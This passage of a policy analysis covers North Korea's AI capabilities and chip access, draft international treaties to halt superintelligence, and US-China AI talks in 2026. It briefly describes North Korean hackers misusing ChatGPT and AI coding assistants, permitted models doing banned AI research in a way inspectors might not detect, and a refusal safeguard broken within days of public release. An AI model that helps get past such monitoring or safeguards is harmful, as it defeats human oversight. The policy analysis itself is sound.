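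The most openly military study had only North Korean authors and appeared in a domestic journal in 2022. It describes a simulated battle in which a program learns by trial and error, earning points for winning, for landing a high share of its artillery shells on the enemy, and for surviving longer. 38 North calls such simulations embryonic, and many university students elsewhere have built something similar.

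### Old graphics cards, and perhaps some new ones

The Institute for National Security Strategy, a Seoul research institute with ties to South Korean intelligence, published a report on North Korean AI in November 2025. Drawing on publications from North Korean universities, it concluded that the country probably has working facial recognition, speech synthesis and visual tracking, according to the Human Rights Foundation. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) explains that these programs are small and designed for places with little power and data. A second report in June 2026 found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

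Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, lists one card as the "RTX 2700", a model Nvidia never sold. The name may be a mistake for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with eight gigabytes of memory. Such a card can run facial recognition or a small language model, but even a room full of them would not be enough to train a frontier model.

University papers show only the minimum computing hardware North Korea has, because an army with better chips would keep them secret. In January 2026, a source in China told Daily NK that powerful state agencies were ordering top graphics processors at tens of thousands of dollars each, and that smugglers were bringing them over the border (*North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China*, 2026). I consider this plausible but unproven, because Daily NK relied on one unnamed person. That person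 also gave no quantities, so we can't tell whether the smugglers brought in ten such chips or a thousand.

Yoon (2025), in a Korean journal article on North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, concludes that the leadership is deliberately developing both fields but lacks energy and hardware. The country also lacks data because its computer network is closed to the outside world.

### Torpedoes, rockets and drones

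Kim Jong Un often describes North Korea's weapons as using AI. In February 2026 he said that a new launcher for 600-millimetre rockets used AI to improve its accuracy. The Institute for the Study of War could not confirm this. In September he toured munitions factories and called for more AI and automation (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). A month later state media announced the test of an AI-equipped torpedo but released no pictures of it (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*).

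The attack drones are more convincing, since North Korea has published footage of them hitting mock-ups of American armoured vehicles. A South Korean lawmaker quoted in Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* said the drones "likely have rudimentary AI that memorizes and studies target shapes". Russia may be helping. It has supplied newer machine tools under a defence deal signed in 2024, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. In October 2026 the two countries' education chiefs also agreed to more exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

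Even if all these claims are true, an agreement on superintelligence would not affect these weapons. Software that recognises the outline of a tank runs on a cheap chip inside the drone, and training it takes far less computation than any proposed treaty would limit.

### Hackers and remote workers

The best-supported claim about North Korea and AI is that North Korean hackers use it, which several companies have reported from their own investigations. Genians, a South Korean security firm, found that a suspected North Korean group had used ChatGPT to draft a fake South Korean military identity card for a deceptive email (Fortune, 2025). *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google described a suspected North Korean group that used AI to deceive staff at cryptocurrency firms and that spread malware through AI coding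 assistants. Security firms have a commercial interest in alarming their customers, and they usually say "suspected" because they can't be sure who was responsible. But they are unlikely to all be wrong, given how many ordinary programmers use the same tools.

Thousands of North Koreans also work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for the state. 38 North reports that they use language models to write job applications and answer technical questions during interviews. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in August 2025 that some of these workers seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. AI may matter more to this fraud than to North Korea's hacking, because it lets people with little skill hold skilled jobs.

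Some of these workers look for jobs at AI companies, and some have permission to steal their employers' technology. An investigator watched one of them interview with an AI company and, on the same day, attract interest from about 20 other companies hiring AI developers. This is a single case, and others cannot examine it because 38 North cites unpublished notes. Still, it suggests how North Korea could learn things that its own universities cannot teach.

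AI does not explain North Korea's largest thefts. South Korea's military estimated North Korea's cyber workforce at about 8,400 people in 2024, ETNews (2026) reports. North Korean hackers stole a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in a single operation. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, The Record reported in November. The attackers hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps had not needed AI.

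### What $6.3 billion could buy

An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its full speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of *C* FLOP on *n* chips therefore takes *C* / (4 × 10¹⁴ × *n*) seconds. The table applies this formula to two runs. The smaller, 10²⁴ FLOP, is the cap in one of the draft agreements on superintelligence. The larger, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model released in 2025. The prices assume $31,000 a chip.

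| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 years | 40,000 years | $31,000 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | $31 million |
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 72 days | $6.2 billion |

The money from Binance would thus pay for about 200,000 chips, enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in ten weeks. This estimate is too high, because the chips would also need servers, cables and a building, and North Korea would not be able to spend everything it stole. But even if half the money were lost in laundering and smuggled chips cost twice the normal price, North Korea could still afford about 50,000 chips.

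Money is therefore not North Korea's main problem. It would have to find a supplier for 200,000 chips, nearly a third of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A data centre with that many chips would have about two and a half times the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, and would draw around 280 megawatts, including cooling. According to South Korean statistics, North Korea generates about 25 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, or 2,900 megawatts on average, so the data centre would take about a tenth of the supply in a country that already has blackouts. Analysts could probably spot its cooling equipment in satellite images, as they did at Horinger.

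North Korea would also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one problem for months. A few companies have such engineers, but North Korea's record of 161 papers in seven years gives no sign that it trains them. As long as suppliers refuse to sell to it, North Korea seems unable to train a frontier model at home.

A thousand chips would be far easier to get. They would cost 0.5% of the Binance haul, use about as much power as a small factory and fit in an ordinary building. If smugglers can get hundreds of thousands of chips into China, they can probably get a thousand into North Korea, so refusing to sell chips to the country does not reliably keep it below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

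For now, North Korea would gain little by crossing that line. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its V3 model in December 2024. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. North Korea could download V3 instead of spending a month training a model with less than a third of that computation.

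If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the 500-fold gap between the two columns will close in about 5.7 years. By around 2031, a thousand H100s could train a model like Grok 4 in a month, provided North Korea had learned the better algorithms.

### Getting a model without training it

Running a trained model takes very little hardware. Some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100 chips. The eight chips cost about $250,000.

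North Korea already seems to be running AI models on its own machines. In August 2026 Genians reported evidence that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up software to do this, with a search tool that could help it go through stolen documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). OpenAI and Google can close hackers' accounts on their own services, but they can't cut off a model running on a computer in Pyongyang. The Institute for National Security Strategy judged in November that the country's first public chatbot, whose name means "Spring of Wisdom", was a modified version of a model released by a foreign company, as Park (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea. That is probably right, since North Korean programmers have often taken free software from the internet and changed it very slightly.

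North Korea could steal a better model than any that companies give away. The hackers who robbed Binance would be hard for an AI company's security team to stop, and a North Korean already employed there might be even harder. 38 North reports thefts of intellectual property but no theft of a frontier model.

North Korea could also rent computing power abroad, which 38 North identified as a gap in controls that mostly cover physical goods. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $2 million, or a fifteenth of the price of a thousand chips.

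Chip controls are still useful against North Korea. One server can help a lot of hackers, but if the government stole a very capable model and wanted thousands of copies to do AI research, it would need thousands of chips to run them. Denying it chips limits how much it can do with a model, and may prevent the most dangerous uses. A cap on training would do neither, because North Korea would not be training anything.

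### Whose help each remedy needs

Keeping AI chips out of North Korea depends on the countries that make them and, even more, on China, because smugglers would get the chips there and take them across its border. China might be more willing to help with this than it was with coal, since a lack of graphics processors would not bring down the North Korean government. Russia matters less for hardware because it makes no advanced AI chips and has trouble buying them, though it can train North Koreans.

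To stop North Korea from renting computing power, cloud companies would have to verify who their customers are, as 38 North recommends. American companies are already barred from serving North Korea, so a further ban would add nothing unless they also checked identities more thoroughly. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips is a poor model because it applies only above about 760 H100s, and a customer with 760 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. A useful rule would have to cover much smaller customers. Every country with a large cloud industry, including China, Singapore and the Gulf states, would have to apply it, because North Korea would need only one careless provider.

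Protecting frontier models from theft requires action by the fewest governments, because only a handful of companies have such models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. The companies also have a selfish reason to cooperate. But this is still hard, because they would have to guard every copy and vet hires more closely, and they could not undo even a single leak.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish many of the strongest, and offering them for free attracts users worldwide. If China told these companies to stop, it would give up a real commercial advantage, and it would surely want American and European developers to stop as well. Even then, North Korea would keep whatever it had already downloaded. A sensible agreement would probably leave most models alone and require developers to test the strongest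 ones for skill at hacking and biology before publishing them, though the weakness of those tests would be a problem here too.

Better defence is the only remedy that needs nobody's consent. A bank can repair its software and an employer can meet new staff in person, whatever China decides. Defence protects against hacking and fraud more than against biological weapons, and it would do little to cut off funding for an AI project. A thousand chips cost so little compared with the Binance theft that exchanges would have to stop nearly every theft before North Korea became unable to afford them.

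## Two draft agreements to stop superintelligence

Researchers have drafted two agreements that would combine chip controls, inspections and penalties to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but no government has adopted either. The United States and China would lead the first and police everyone else. Under the second, smaller countries would join together to restrain the United States and China.

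The first draft agreement came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with present methods could plausibly cause human extinction. They want to halt its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which may take decades.

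### What MIRI's draft would forbid

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
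| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The cap is low. DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model in 2024, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make training runs of the same size more powerful. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap and publicly released many of them. Governments cannot recall the released models, but the separate limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much.

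Sixteen H100 chips are more than almost any individual owns. Running at half their full speed with 8-bit numbers, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (The five-year figure in the earlier table on North Korea is based on 16-bit numbers and a slightly lower efficiency.) A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow for most forbidden training. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models on them.

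Governments would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into a monitored facility, which looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. An appendix to their own draft allows until the second year to register the smallest clusters.

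The draft also bans research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking the most important people seems feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so it seems infeasible to track everyone who might have a useful idea. As a precedent for restricting research, Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out.

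### Who could refuse an inspection

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run the monitoring and update the limits. Its director could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Updating limits this way would be much faster than amending an ordinary treaty, but it would also mean that every other party accepted rules written by two governments.

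Any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council approved, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with about five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No country would have to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year.

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, the draft lets the two most important states, China and the United States, vote on inspections of their own sites, and either could block one. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and on the inspectors already in the other's declared data centres. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, which would help, but those inspectors would not see a secret site.

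### Leaving

A party could leave after giving twelve months' notice, three times what Finke recommends. During that year it would have to move its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines to a place the council approved, or permanently disable them. North Korea faced no such requirement when it left the NPT.

The exit rule would work best on a small state that had bought its chips from other parties. A state with big data centres could skip the notice and expel the inspectors. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the 10²⁴ cap in less than three hours and match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two months. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres to permanently shut down the chips there, or they could place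 important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left. Either safeguard would be extremely hard to negotiate, but without something similar the exit rule would do little to restrain the two states that matter most.

### States that stay outside

The draft would bar parties from supplying AI chips, or the machines to make them, to any state that does not join. Parties would also need permission to sell such states other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in every modern phone. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear safeguards.

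A state outside the agreement could undermine it without coming close to building superintelligence. In an essay, MIRI points out that such a state could shelter laboratories and researchers trying to escape the rules, or sell AI services more cheaply because its companies would not have to comply. Parties would also have to pay to monitor that state. MIRI therefore proposes rewarding states that join, for example with access to the coalition's data centres and help with costs for poorer countries, and banning imports of AI services from states that refuse. Parties' citizens could not fund, teach or supply forbidden research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest.

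If a state went ahead anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against another party, a former party or a state that never joined. These include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against whoever carried them out.

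The trigger is broader than it first appears, because the draft's definitions treat any unauthorised training above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. If India stayed outside the agreement and trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a party could read the text as permitting an attack on the data centre used, even though such a model would be years behind the frontier.

Most of this would change little for North Korea, which is already under sanctions and has nuclear weapons. The main gain would come from China, which would have to track every AI chip from the factory onwards, closing the route by which smugglers can supply North Korea. A North Korean cluster of a thousand chips might still go undetected, as Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could find a cluster of that size.

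*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more hopeful answer. It argues that if the great powers all believed their survival was at stake and said plainly that they would defend themselves, even a leader who disagreed about the danger would probably back down. That seems right for a weak state with no nuclear weapons. North Korea built its bomb despite years of warnings that it was unacceptable, but China and the United States never jointly threatened it the way they would under this draft.

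### How the limits erode

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take only 10²², a hundredth as much, after

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, which gives 4.2 years. By then anyone could train a system with that capability on 16 H100 chips in about a week, without telling the inspectors. To prevent this, governments would have to shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster by two-thirds a year as well, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so ordinary home computers would exceed the limit after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues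 doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap at the top of the range would also erode. At the same rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would fit under the cap after 4.2 years. Inspectors might then approve training that matched the capabilities of today's largest runs.

Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the draft's first author, measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's scores falls. It fell about 60-fold a year by one way of averaging the data and 16-fold by another. The essay's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

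| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a 10²⁴ capability to reach 10²² |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 13 months |

Most other estimates are near the top of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all between three- and fourfold. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the 60-fold essay found a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score believable, but thought it overstated progress in the algorithms themselves. The draft's limit weakens whenever a developer can reach a dangerous capability with less computation, whether the saving comes from algorithms, better data or copying a stronger model.

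A cap may also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from larger training runs, because some methods save more computation at larger scales. Developers who could not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would then gain less from those methods.

The training limits depend on the ban on research, which is meant to prevent discoveries that would let developers train equally capable models with less computation. The ban is also the hardest rule to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it. A single discovery could greatly weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) says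 that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable.

### The models that already exist

The draft restricts training far more than use. Scher and colleagues justified this in August 2025 by saying it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore check whether chips were training a new model without examining how existing models were being used.

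That assumption no longer looks safe. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Such tasks are a large part of AI research, though not all of it. If the agreement took effect now, a company could comply with the training limits while thousands of copies of a permitted model searched for the better algorithms that the draft forbids people to seek. This might look to an inspector like ordinary chatbot use.

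Scher and colleagues anticipated this. They wrote that once a model could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive checks. Inspectors might have to read what users ask the models, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Or governments might have to switch off the strongest models, taking away products that people already rely on.

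Using an existing model can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI research. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks. A cap on new training would not stop the use of such a model once it had been trained.

### Conjecture's draft for middle powers

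MIRI's draft cannot take effect without the United States and China. Conjecture, an AI company in London, has proposed an agreement for middle powers that don't want to wait for them. These countries are too weak to win a race to superintelligence or to stop it alone. Their alternative to the agreement is to ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of what it builds and respects their independence after it wins.

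The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India would together roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. Any country, including a superpower, could avoid these restrictions by joining and accepting checks like those in MIRI's draft.

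Members would agree in advance on a list of red lines in AI research and on a penalty for crossing each. The penalties would begin with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them at the same time, so that a superpower could not blame any one country. In the most extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves by force.

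Conjecture hopes countries will join as they joined the Montreal Protocol, with each new member making it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other. A government that expects superintelligence in twenty years might give in to an embargo, but one that expects it in two might accept enormous losses for a chance to dominate everyone else.

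The coalition's weak point is that the United States or China could pressure members to leave one at a time. Suppose the coalition has 25 members and the United States can do 100 units of economic harm. If it spread the harm evenly, each member would suffer 4 units. If it instead threatened one member with all 100, that government would have a strong reason to leave, and each departure would make the next threat more convincing. The United States might not have to carry out many of these threats. It could also offer a trade deal or cheap access to its AI models to the first member to leave.

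One of the drafters has acknowledged that the first version did not address this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members who leave. These would help only if the remaining members were willing to impose them while under pressure themselves. The drafter put more weight on members' own beliefs, arguing that a government would be hard to buy off with a trade deal if it believed an American superintelligence would effectively end its independence.

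The members with the most leverage would also be the easiest for the United States to threaten. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could seriously damage American AI by withholding chipmaking machines, memory and processors. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and South Korea and Taiwan both gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. The coalition could hold China back more easily, because the Netherlands and Japan already restrict what they sell it. The most likely result of a partial coalition might therefore be a larger American lead.

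Others recommend nearly the opposite strategy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that dependence on American or Chinese AI is dangerous but advises middle powers to keep valuable partnerships and build enough capacity of their own to bargain. Forethought suggests that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help the United States stay ahead of China, and use America's need for their help to secure their own position. This is a more realistic way for a small ally to gain influence, but it would do nothing to stop superintelligence and would probably bring it closer.

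### Would any government sign?

Neither superpower is about to adopt either draft. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, and Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants a treaty, sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Support outside government has broadened. Miotti lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among those who called for a prohibition in 2025, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits.

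MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. It also describes a gradual route, in which the two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between their AI officials, notify each other of major training runs, and test inspection methods together before agreeing on limits.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an agreement to stop superintelligence with wartime alliances. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. These cases show that bitter rivals can cooperate against a common threat. But the German army had already crossed the Soviet border, and neither government needed persuading that it was dangerous. Governments still disagree about whether superintelligence would be a threat or a prize. If the first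 undeniable evidence of danger is a system that nobody can control, it will come too late for an agreement.

Waiting for a crisis would also make an AI treaty less effective, a problem most arms control does not have. Each year without a deal adds more chips to find and more capable models that a ban on training cannot remove.

### A pretext for war

A government could use Protective Actions as cover for a war it wanted for other reasons. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A secret AI project would be easier to allege than a chemical weapons plant, because a forbidden data centre can look just like a lawful one.

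Under the safeguards in Scher and colleagues' draft, an attacker would need credible evidence and would normally have to try other measures first. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not seek territory or regime change, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against a threat this serious whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to have rules.

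The review is the weakest of these. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Each party would also judge for itself, before attacking, whether the evidence was credible. Requiring an independent panel to examine the evidence first would slow a response by days but make abuse considerably harder. This requirement would matter most if the accused state had nuclear weapons, or an ally that did.

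Whether force would be legal depends partly on whether the target state has joined the treaty. Joining could count as advance consent to limited force on a state's territory, though lawyers would dispute this, and a state that stays out has given no such consent. MIRI's draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and Conjecture's would go further by equating some AI research with an armed attack. Signing either treaty would not settle the question, because Article 103 of the Charter puts members' Charter duties above their duties under any other treaty. Even lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent, and a training run that might produce something dangerous months later would rarely meet that requirement.

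The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but the two drafts differ greatly in how likely a veto would be. If the United States and China led the coalition, only Russia, Britain or France would be left to veto action against an outsider. Either the United States or China could block action alone if they were the targets.

### Surveillance and lost benefits

Governments would need to know who owns powerful chips, what runs on them and what some researchers are working on. In an authoritarian state, the agency enforcing the research ban could easily use this information against dissidents. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but consider the alternative worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. Their argument is serious, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, and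 it doesn't protect researchers whom the police target under the ban. Narrower legal powers and outside oversight would reduce the danger in democracies, but an international body could hardly enforce them elsewhere.

The draft would also hold back general-purpose AI that might do much good. Existing models would remain available, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it considered safe. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would still cost industry and financial markets a lot, and that the United States would give up its lead. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these losses. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expects advanced AI to cure diseases that kill millions every year, could reasonably reject the agreement.

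Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a milder plan, in which the United States and China would agree on a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year. This would lose fewer benefits, and both governments might accept it more easily. But someone would have to judge, at every step, whether the next model was safe to build, and MIRI's main reason for a low cap is that nobody can do this reliably.

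### When would it end?

There is no agreed point at which a halt or a slowdown should end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The agreement would continue until the council agreed to change it.

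Finke searched earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, for a model and found none that would end once it met a test of success. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke then compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be little evidence that stronger systems are safe, and anyone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an accident. Progress in safety would be the best measure of the actual danger, but it would also be the hardest condition to agree on.

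Finke describes an experiment in which developers built a defence against harmful requests. After 3,000 hours of testing, no tester had defeated it on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had relaxed its limits after the first result would have been relying on a defence that soon failed.

Finke proposes a compromise in which the restrictions would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the restrictions by two years or end them. Scher and colleagues think five years would reduce the risk but might well be too short.

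A deadlock would end Finke's agreement but leave MIRI's in force. Under Finke's, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition and extension, much as Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. Under MIRI's, the same government would be stuck in the agreement unless it gave up its chips, which would tempt it to cheat or leave without notice. A fixed term might get more signatures, because leaders would know what they were giving up, but it would give every laboratory a date to prepare for.

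## The United States and China in 2026: talks and verification

Neither draft agreement is likely to stop superintelligence unless the United States and China both accept limits. The two governments held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. By early December they had promised to keep talking and to set up a way to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to limit anything either was building.

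### The written commitments

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of the results. AI is one of the items on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is in November.

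The White House used nearly the same words in its fact sheet, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about systems more capable than humans at everything. The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

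The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Analysts still thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

The incident channel is the more concrete of the two commitments, but neither government has explained which incidents it covers or what they would tell each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

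Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle these details in November. One person involved said there had been too little time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists possible topics for the November session. The two sides might define a "major risk", then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Agreeing on consequences would make reporting through a hotline closer to an obligation.

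### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Remarks are the main source for what they agreed there on AI, and the two governments stressed different things.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI (September) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November | Both governments' published lists |
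| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both governments' published lists |
| Human control (November) | Humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI | AI must always remain under human control | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and by Xi |
| Further cooperation (November) | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | The two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks | Remarks by Trump and by Xi |

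Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese state news agency's account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention it either. In that account, Xi speaks of human control in general terms, and Trump proposes cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Bessent's account and the Chinese one are compatible, but Xi's words would commit China to much less.

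The guardrails are even vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details of them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders talked about superintelligence without discussing its definition.

### Has the dialogue met?

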